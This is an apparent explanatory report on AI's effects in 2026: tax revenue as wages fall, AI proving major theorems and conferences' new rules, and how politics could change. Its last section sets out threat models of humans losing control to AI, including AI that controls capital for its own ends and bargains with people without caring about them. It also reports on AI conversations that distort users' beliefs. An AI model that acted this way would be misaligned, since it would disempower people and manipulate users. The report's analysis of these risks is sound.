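Individual income taxes supplied 52.7 percent of the US federal government's $5.4 trillion in revenue in fiscal year 2026, and social insurance taxes supplied another 33.5 percent, according to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. The total of 86 percent overstates the role of wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains. Taxes withheld from pay and some other regular income, such as pensions, are a closer measure. They made up 67 percent of revenue in the first seven months of the fiscal year, according to the Congressional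 Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

Withheld taxes are worth about 11 percent of GDP. In the extreme 2030 scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If withheld taxes fell in proportion, the government would lose revenue worth nearly 3 percent of GDP while many more people needed help.

Raising tax rates on the remaining wages could make up for this only for a while. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labor can raise. If *s* is the labor share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay, then

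maximum revenue / output = *s* / (1 + *εs*).

US taxes at all levels of government total about 25 percent of GDP. With *ε* at 0.5, a tax on labor alone could raise that much until the labor share fell to 29 percent. At that share, the tax rate would have to be 87.5 percent.

Several other institutions also depend on wages:

- **Pensions:** Workers and employers together pay 12.4 percent of wages, up to a limit, into Social Security. The money mostly goes to people who are already retired, and each worker's own pension later depends on past earnings.
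- **Health insurance:** About half of Americans have insurance through an employer, either their own or a family member's. People who lose a job can lose their insurance with it.
- **Unemployment insurance:** States tax employers' payrolls and usually pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Only people with a recent work history qualify, so a graduate who never finds a first job gets nothing.

Unemployment insurance works for people between jobs but would do little for those whose occupations had disappeared. If many such people claimed it at once, they would drain its funds as the payrolls that finance them shrank.

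### What could replace wages

The main proposals differ greatly in size. The table gives one example of each, with US GDP at about $33 trillion.

| Policy | Example | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $25,000 each for 5 million people | Costs $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Cash transfers | $1,000 a month for all 270 million adults | Costs $3.2 trillion | 10% |
| Public fund | Owns $3.3 trillion in assets and pays out 5% | Pays $165 billion | 0.5% |
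| Computing tax | 10% of current spending on data centers | Raises $84 billion | 0.3% |

**Retraining** is cheap, and economists like it best, but results vary. In a large federal trial in the 2010s, offering job seekers money for training on top of career counseling did little to raise their earnings over 30 months. But in a 2022 review of randomized trials, Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that programs that prepare people for specific jobs with local employers raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training.

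The main objection to retraining is that it requires jobs to train people for. Retraining makes sense in the scenarios for 2030, where pay rises for work outside offices and analysts could become electricians. But it can't restore anyone's income if machines can do the new job as cheaply as the old one.

**Cash transfers** can provide income even when there are no jobs. In an American trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with a group that received $50 a month, they were two percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less a week on average. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years without having to look for work. They worked about six days more in the second year than other unemployed people, although a change in benefit rules makes that comparison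 less clear.

These trials suggest that most people keep working when they receive a modest income. They can't show what would happen if everyone received it for life and paid the taxes to fund it, or if there were no work to find.

The usual objections to unconditional payments of $1,000 a month are that they cost too much and lead people to work less. Both objections weaken as machines improve. If output were ten times as large, the payments would cost 1 percent of GDP instead of 10, and losing some hours of human work would hardly matter. Korinek and Lockwood would then make payments depend on working only if work had benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or daily structure. The harder problem is that people without wages would depend on a government continuing to pay them.

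Transfers could also support demand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas supposes that labor's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent, and that workers spend 90 percent of any extra income while owners spend only 20 percent. Demand then collapses and output falls by 48 percent, even though machines could produce far more. Imas thinks such a fall is unlikely, but weaker demand could still slow growth.

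**A public fund** gives people income from capital instead of wages. Alaska has done this on a small scale with oil money. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which is now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The fund has paid almost everyone in the state a yearly dividend since 1982, including $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

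Alaska's dividend is far too small to live on. Paying every US adult $1,000 a month from a fund that distributes 5 percent a year would take about $65 trillion, roughly twice US GDP. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a smaller fund could still be useful insurance. The $3.3 trillion fund in the table would pay each adult about $600 a year now. If AI raised the value of its assets tenfold, it would pay $6,000 a year, and if AI fell short of expectations, people would still have their wages.

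A government has to buy the assets before their prices rise, using money it could spend on something else. It would also own shares in companies it regulates. Politicians can redirect the income, as Alaska's have done since 2016 by cutting dividends to help pay for state services. Restrepo suggests another version, in which the public owns computing power, much as Alaska owns its oil.

**Taxes on capital or computing** could pay for any of these policies, but their effects depend heavily on what is taxed. A tax on chips, for example, would raise the cost of every scan a hospital reads with AI and discourage companies from building data centers. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services only when households buy them for their own use, as part of a general tax on consumption.

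A consumption tax falls on people who live off their wealth as well as those who live off wages. If the rate stays constant, the tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. A 25 percent tax on purchases works like a 20 percent tax on wages and on the wealth people already have. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5 percent, and the $1,000 monthly payment would add another 15 percentage points. At rates that high, people would be more likely to evade the tax or do more things for themselves, so Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital income as a second-best option.

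Existing taxes on profits are moving in the opposite direction. Corporate tax receipts fell by 23 percent in the first five months of fiscal year 2026 because a 2025 law lets companies deduct more of their investment, according to Fox Business' *Budget deficit hits $1 trillion in first five months of fiscal year*. In theory, letting companies deduct all investment at once is a good design, because it taxes only unusually high profits, which companies would have pursued anyway. But when companies can also deduct interest on their loans, the tax can become a subsidy.

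Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that a tax on machines that replace workers would encourage companies to develop machines that help workers instead. This is a reason to tax computing early, despite the damage to investment, because the tax can have this effect only while human labor is still worth a good deal.

Consumption taxes would eventually fail too if AI systems controlled most capital and used it for their own purposes, because people would buy only a small part of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on such capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4 percent. Capital that grew at 15 percent a year without the tax would still grow at about 11 percent with it,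 so public income could rise very quickly if people still had the power to collect the tax.

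## Mathematics in 2026, where AI now proves major theorems

During 2026 AI became better than people at proving new theorems, the part of a pure mathematician's job that brought the most prestige. Mathematicians have had only months to rethink how they publish, hire and train students. Theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to study what computers can and can't do, is in the same position.

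### Dozens of open problems in a few months

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and calls the best systems superhuman at this work.

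The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the recent results. Another is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An OpenAI model solved it in 88 hours in September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In October the same model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among the results in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can reliably get closer to the best answer than the standard methods do, assuming that the hardest of these problems have no fast exact solution.

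OpenAI published that proof on October 6 in a set of 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly disproving conjectures.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 percent of them, or about one in 17. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. The upper figure is about three months' pay for a postdoctoral researcher in the United States, and specialists had failed for decades to solve many of these problems.

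Counting solved problems is a crude measure of progress, because mathematicians often cared about an open problem mainly for the methods they expected to invent while trying to solve it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv, the site where mathematicians post new papers, doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the value of this extra work is hard to measure.

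### Checking proofs that nobody has read

Mathematicians normally trust a proof because other specialists have read it. They can't read 722 papers quickly, and many of OpenAI's are more than 100 pages long. Software can do much of the checking if someone translates the proof into Lean. Four days after the October release, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

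Even with a Lean proof, people must check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but people who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

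A correct proof can also be too long for anyone to learn from. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that some of the world's leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. So Conrad's objection seems to be about a delay between proof and understanding. It is much less certain that people will put in the same effort for hundreds of less famous results.

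### New rules at a leading conference

The clearest institutional response so far comes from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Its program committee, the 99 researchers who choose the papers, explained in a document on its 2027 rules that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone wanted the answer. People who write papers this way would give poor talks, and STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other in person.

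The committee also expected more papers than it could properly discuss. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list has 1,665 papers, or about 17 per committee member. If the committee was the same size in previous years, each member had about eight.

Each person may submit at most five papers, a limit meant to protect referees' time. It can stop one researcher from submitting 30 papers, but not 1,000 newcomers from submitting one each. Submissions more than doubled even with the limit in place.

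STOC also requires authors to give their names, and its committee posts every submission publicly. Many conferences hide authors' names so that referees judge only the work, but STOC wants authors to stand behind their papers, and knowing the names makes it easier to avoid referees with conflicts of interest. Posting submissions discourages unfinished drafts and lets referees use AI on a paper without breaching confidentiality. The call for papers requires every listed author to be human, which would exclude OpenAI's October papers, since the company named no authors.

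The most unusual rule checks understanding by requiring each paper to come with a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the hardest steps. Authors may use AI to make the slides but have to give the talk themselves. Referees don't have to watch the videos, which would total nearly 700 hours at 25 minutes each. But the instructions let them reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

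A video is a weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. It could also count against good researchers who speak badly or are not fluent in English. The committee says all its rules are experiments and plans to keep only the ones that work.

Other institutions have set different limits on the use of AI. The film academy that awards the Oscars accepts only screenplays written by people, according to WTOP News' *Oscars organization expands international film eligibility, addresses AI in new rules* (2026). STOC lets AI find the proof as long as a person discloses its use and can explain the result. In May 2026 arXiv chose a still looser rule, which bans authors for a year if their papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI text (Maruccia, 2026).

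### Credit and hiring

Universities have long hired mathematicians largely for the theorems they proved. The number and difficulty of those theorems were evidence of a candidate's ability, but they are much weaker evidence now that anyone with a good model can produce such theorems. In an interview, Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works on group theory (the mathematics of symmetry), named two problems that people might try to solve with AI. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him a solution to one of them, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to GeekWeek's Polish article *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy*.

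Hiring committees could respond by considering only perhaps three of a candidate's recent works and testing how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then gain nothing from a fourth paper and would do better to spend the time mastering the first three.

Such a rule would treat older and younger researchers differently if committees still counted all earlier work. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 could list many theorems from before AI began producing them in large numbers. A student who starts now would have three papers and an interview, so committees would rely more on the interview and on letters from supervisors. Both are open to favoritism, which counting publications was partly meant to limit.

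Theorems were an imperfect measure of talent even before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says his brightest mathematical idea was never published, although other researchers have cited the preprint dozens of times. The hard part was finding the right definitions, and the rest followed more or less by itself. If committees start to reward good definitions and clear explanations, some people who did badly under the old system could do better.

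AI companies have also made researchers more secretive. After the Navier–Stokes result, an academic suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer end their papers with open conjectures, because they fear that bots will collect them, and that others publish early so that AI doesn't beat them to a result. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, warned in September that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that people will stop sharing promising ideas, which would undo centuries of open science.

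### The work left to mathematicians

Many mathematicians say their real work was always understanding, and that AI has taken over only the part that people could count. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of MRI scans, which became much faster after researchers found in the mid-2000s that they could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements. The discovery required knowledge of several fields and a good initial question, which the mathematician doubts current AI would have asked.

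In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer warns that mathematicians who rely on such distinctions and limit themselves to work that still looks human will have a smaller and smaller role. He argues that they should take a much broader view of what they do. Sauer had found a favorite method of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in OpenAI's solutions to two largely unrelated problems. The shortened Riemann proof supports his warning, since making a proof digestible is one of the jobs that others hoped to keep.

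Some mathematicians want to resist instead. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, often compared to a Nobel prize, signed an open letter, and more than 8,000 colleagues have since added their names. The signatories argue that companies use open problems to test their models, and so close lines of inquiry before anyone has learned much from them. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, describes open problems as a resource that the profession built up over centuries and that gave it long-term goals and a measure of progress.

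Thomas Bloom, who keeps a well-known list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, was more hopeful about clearing them away. He wanted modern methods to dispose of the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems that would mark the limits of human knowledge (Quanta Magazine, 2026). That would work well if AI solved only the minor problems, but in group theory, OpenAI's release included solutions to probably eight of the ten problems that Fournier-Facio had most hoped to see solved in a lifetime. The supply of good problems now depends on how fast people and AI can think of new ones, and there is little evidence yet about how good AI is at that.

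Training new mathematicians may be the hardest thing to replace. Supervisors used to give doctoral students problems that were new but manageable, and AI can now solve many of them. A student can still work through such a problem as an exercise, but can no longer publish the solution. Henry Bradford, also writing in Proofs and Prompts, worries that bright young people will not spend years learning the craft without the reward of publication. If they don't, fewer people will eventually be able to judge whether a machine's theorem is interesting.

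djbinder compares mathematicians with professional Go players, who went on competing with each other after AI surpassed them. Mathematics is different because a theorem stays proved, so nobody can win the same prize twice. But mathematicians do value second proofs if they explain more. On the same day that Anthropic's proof came out, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis after almost 12 years of work without AI. It takes a completely different approach, and Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible.

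### Teaching jobs and student numbers

As far as anyone has measured, AI has not yet put many mathematicians out of work. Most work at universities, which fund their posts partly through the calculus and statistics courses they teach to students of other subjects. Theoretical computer scientists' jobs similarly depend on how many people want to study computing.

The number of mathematics students probably depends more on the job market than on whether humans or AI prove the theorems. Job prospects for young people have worsened in occupations exposed to AI, which gives students good reason to choose another subject.

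Enrollment can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Technology companies cut hiring after the pandemic boom, and computer science enrollment fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000 but later recovered.

International students make up a much bigger share of graduate students than of undergraduates, so tighter visa rules would reduce graduate numbers most. Some students may also choose new degrees in AI or data science that the statistics count separately. Figures by nationality and type of degree would help tell these causes apart.

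### How far other professions resemble mathematics

Mathematics had few barriers to fast automation. A computer can check a proof, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and nobody needs a license to publish a theorem. Medicine, law and school teaching differ in all three respects.

| Work | How people learn whether it was good | Cost of a failed attempt | Who has to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
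| Proving a theorem | A computer checks the proof | Computing time | Nobody |
| Treating a patient | The patient recovers or doesn't, over days or years | Possible injury or death | Medical regulators |
| Arguing a court case | A judge rules, often months later | A client's money or freedom | Courts and licensing bodies |
| Teaching a child | Tests show part of it, later life the rest | Months of a childhood | School authorities and parents |

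The first difference probably matters most, because AI companies can train a model on millions of proofs and have software check every attempt, but they can't do the same with childhoods. Defector makes a similar distinction within science. Physicists need experiments to choose between theories that are equally sound on paper, and an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Theoretical computer science, which needs no experiments, changed almost as fast as mathematics.

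Each profession also includes some work that, like mathematics, can be checked automatically. Software can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, and it can mark algebra exercises. These tasks could change within a few years while the rest of the job changes slowly. Licensing won't necessarily stop lawyers from using AI for them. Oklahoma's Supreme Court lets people use AI without disclosing it but holds them fully responsible for what they file, according to Zvi's *AI #161 Part 1*.

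The pressure on referees is likely to spread faster than AI's ability to prove theorems did, because AI-written submissions take time to review even when they are wrong. According to the STOC committee, ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Court clerks, grant committees and school admissions offices also read what strangers send them, and few have a tool like Lean to help them decide what deserves attention.

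## How politics and culture could change if institutions need people less

Governments, companies and media need people as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and audiences, which gives them a reason to treat people reasonably well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing people with AI would weaken this reason, and that humanity could then permanently lose control of its institutions even if no AI ever rebelled.

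### The economy, the state and culture

People influence the economy by working and by spending. A nurse can leave for a hospital with better hours, and shops stock what customers will pay for. If machines did the work, most people would lose their influence as workers and much of their influence as customers, since they buy things mainly with wages. A manager who wanted to keep human staff would have to compete with firms that used machines instead.

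Kulveit and colleagues consider three things that governments need from people, the first of which is tax revenue. As long as this revenue comes mostly from wages, a government gains when its people are healthy, educated and employed. If it came from AI companies instead, pleasing those companies would matter more to the government.

The second is security. A government that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police who will obey. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A commander of autonomous drones would not have that problem. The third is the legal system, which people could find hard to understand or challenge if AI wrote the laws and settled disputes.

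Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI can produce songs, news and arguments in vast quantities, so an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its followers.

People normally use one institution to correct another. For example, voters make governments regulate companies, and newspapers expose corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these corrections would fail together. An AI company could spend its profits on lobbying and on media that favor automation. If this loosened the laws, the company could replace more workers, who would then have less money to fight back.

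*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline starts with culture, because culture shapes how people vote and what they want from the economy. It cites social media algorithms as proof that software can already radicalize politics, but that evidence is disputed. Around the 2020 US election, researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarized their views were.

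### Countries that live on oil

The closest existing test is a country whose government is funded mainly by oil. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, argued that a government with enough oil money doesn't need to tax its people, and so can buy off or repress its opponents. Political scientists call such countries rentier states.

Some evidence supports this. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows countries after their oil output peaked. Fifteen years later, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points above its trend, mainly because of countries whose output peaked after 1980.

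In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally harms democracy. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major producers, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner find the harmful effect almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there the effect may not be real, because some of the smallest monarchies might not exist as separate countries without oil.

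Norway is the best-known oil democracy. It taxes each extra krone of oil profit at 78 percent and puts its oil income into a public fund (Norwegian Petroleum, *The government's revenues*). The state expects 686 billion kroner from oil and gas in 2026 (Norwegian Ministry of Energy, *Revised national budget 2026*, 2026) and plans to spend 579 billion from the fund (Solsvik, *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026*). Yet democratic accountability there has stayed remarkably high, according to UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?*

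But Norway still needs its taxpayers. Non-petroleum taxes came to just over 40 percent of the mainland economy in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. That is roughly three times what the government takes from the fund. Norway also had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before it found much oil. Its history shows that an established democracy can manage a windfall, but it doesn't show that democracy would last if the government no longer needed people's taxes.

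The Gulf monarchies come closer to that situation. Their citizens get free health care and many get government jobs, but they have little say in who governs, so people could become comfortable yet powerless. Kuwait did have an elected parliament for most of the period from 1963 to 2024, when its emir suspended it.

Even these states need human soldiers, officials and millions of foreign workers. General AI might do all of that work, so the comparison with oil understates the danger in this respect. But it may also overstate the danger, because oil money usually goes straight to the government, while AI profits go first to companies and their shareholders. A ruler would have to take control of those profits before relying on them for revenue.

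### Votes and property

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A majority that had lost its wages could vote to tax AI companies heavily. But voting works only if losing governments leave office and officials carry out the winners' policies. Those who refuse today risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient police, and automation would reduce those risks.

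People would also still own capital. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. Owners could have AI invest for them and warn them when they were losing control.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way while a small group of owners, executives and officials kept theirs. He doubts that this group would also lose control if AI reliably did what its developers wanted. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. For people outside the small group, though, extreme concentration of power might not be much better than everyone losing control.

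Legal ownership may also protect people less than Davidson expects. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge compares people who rely on ownership to the aristocrats who owned the land when industry overtook farming. But a reader of the essay argues from the same history that a group can peacefully lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. British monarchs also still have their palaces, although governments now act in their name without asking what they want. However, the monarchs' loss of power was not gradual enough to go unnoticed, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649.

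### AI that works for citizens

AI could give ordinary people abilities that only organizations have now. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that AI agents could fill in forms, claim benefits, draft policy proposals and run campaigns for people who can't afford lawyers or lobbyists.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. People most liked taking part in a discussion themselves, followed by having AI agents represent them in one, and then giving their views to a single AI system. So agents may be a good substitute where millions of people can't all join in, but people don't seem to want them to replace human discussion altogether.

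The main difficulty is that richer people and companies can buy better agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when AI agents negotiate, the side with the weaker agent tends to lose. It suggests remedies, including a basic agent for everyone. It also points out that agents could reduce the power online platforms already have over users, so the overall effect on inequality is uncertain.

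### Whether competition forces people out

Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that keep people in charge to lose to those that don't. How fast that happens depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose two equally large firms compete. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 20 percent a year, while the other has people review important decisions. If review cuts the second firm's growth to 15 percent, that firm will have 30 percent of their combined business after 20 years, but if its growth falls only to 19.5 percent, it will still have 48 percent.

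Governments could remove even the larger disadvantage by requiring every firm to review decisions, although firms abroad might not be covered. Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. The race between American and Chinese companies is a reason to doubt this, since leaders can see the danger and still fear falling behind.

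The economist Tyler Cowen objects on different grounds in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He notes that an individual has almost no power against a society united against him, yet societies rarely exploit people this way because their members don't collude. He sees no argument that AIs would collude against humans, and he expects checks and balances to last. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require collusion. American farmers bought tractors without coordinating, and most of their horses disappeared as a result.

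Unlike horses, however, people can organize. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives.

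Workers have already won some limits on AI and automation. Dorrell gives two examples in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Hollywood screenwriters won protections against AI after striking for nearly five months in 2023, and US dockworkers secured protection against fully automated equipment, though not a total ban on automation. Both groups won because their employers still needed them, so resistance is likely to work best early, before AI can do the strikers' jobs.

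Conflict could also damage democracy. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in the year Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal as unemployment rose after the eurozone crisis.

### How much leverage people need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the argument about leverage into a formula. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need in order to be as well off as before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that AI could produce without people, and *γ* the fraction that people could destroy if the two sides fell out. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will leave them better off than before only if

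*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that people need only 10 percent of them. If AI could produce 80 percent of its output alone, it would lose at least 20 percent without people's cooperation, so a deal that is good for people is possible. They still might not get it, because AI could have more bargaining power. If AI needed no help, a good deal would be possible only if people could destroy more than 10 percent of its output.

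Even if resources became 100 times as productive, so that people needed only 1 percent of them, an AI that neither needed nor feared people would have no reason to hand over that 1 percent. This answers the common argument that growth will make it easy to provide for people. The formula applies equally if the stronger side is a small group of people who control AI and the weaker side is everyone else. Mohseni also finds that suppliers keep leverage only if nobody can undercut them, which explains why dockworkers needed a union.

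Mohseni's conclusion depends on three assumptions that could be wrong: that AI will need people less as it improves, that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI produces, and that the AI will want what people have. If it were content with other resources, people would keep their old standard of living even without leverage.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring the loss of control by identifying which groups can settle a decision. For example, a city might give AI systems some of the seats on a nine-seat planning board that decides by majority.

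| Seats held by AI | Five-member majorities made up only of people | Share of the people who must agree to win without AI votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 56% |
| 1 | 56 | 63% |
| 2 | 21 | 71% |
| 3 | 6 | 83% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | Not possible |

If AI holds four of the nine seats, people still have a majority, but when one of them dissents, the other four need an AI vote. People could also lose influence while holding all nine seats, if AI chose which three of 100 applications they saw. Moon and Boudreaux recommend setting a minimum level of human participation for decisions in areas such as war and democratic government, and checking whether organizations could still take decisions back from AI.

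### Companions, newspapers and the 2026 election

AI is already common in people's private lives. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly. The effects are less clear. In a four-week trial of 981 adults by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

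*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that AI might distort people's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. Because hundreds of millions of people use AI, even that rate could affect many of them. Users also gave the riskier conversations higher ratings, so companies that train AI to please users could make the problem worse. The paper adds that people who let AI shape their work too much may still outcompete those who work without it, and so spread values few people would have chosen.

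In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran detection software on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. They estimated that AI had written all or part of about 9 percent. They checked 100 of these by hand, and only five disclosed the use of AI. AI is far from dominating the news, but readers often can't tell when it has written what they read.

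Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, up from around $60,000 in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). About 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The $187 million was less than 2 percent of the $10.8 billion in total spending that AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected for the 2026 campaign.

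Some of these ads used AI only to replace stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By October 11 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose its use, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

Conversations with AI may influence voters more than AI-made ads do. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The conversations moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for ordinary political ads in earlier elections. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would have to choose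 to do on their own.

### Health and wealth without happiness

Even if people kept their influence and shared in the gains, they might not feel much better off. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in June and July 2026 and reported the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress was slow. The median expert also expected rapid progress to bring annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria down from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress, and growth in rich countries to 5 percent a year by 2050.

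Yet the forecasters expected the world's average life satisfaction to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progressed. They pointed out that the average had barely moved in over a decade, even during the pandemic. Some expected a few people to receive most of the new wealth, and others feared that people would lose their sense of purpose.

This may be too pessimistic for poor countries. People in rich countries give much higher scores, about 7.7 in Finland, probably partly because they have good health care and reliable incomes. But the world economy has grown a good deal over the past decade without raising the average score.

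### Keynes and the 15-hour week

Predictions about what people will do with greater wealth have a poor record. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He was right about living standards in Britain and the United States. But employees in US private firms still work about 34 hours a week, compared with around 48 for full-time workers in the late 1920s.

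At today's productivity, someone who worked 15 hours a week instead of 34 would produce 44 percent as much. If productivity has grown by 2 percent a year, that is what a worker produced in a full week around 1985. So many people could in principle have the 15-hour week Keynes predicted if they accepted a mid-1980s income. Few employers offer that choice, and most people seem to want the better homes, health care and education that others around them have.

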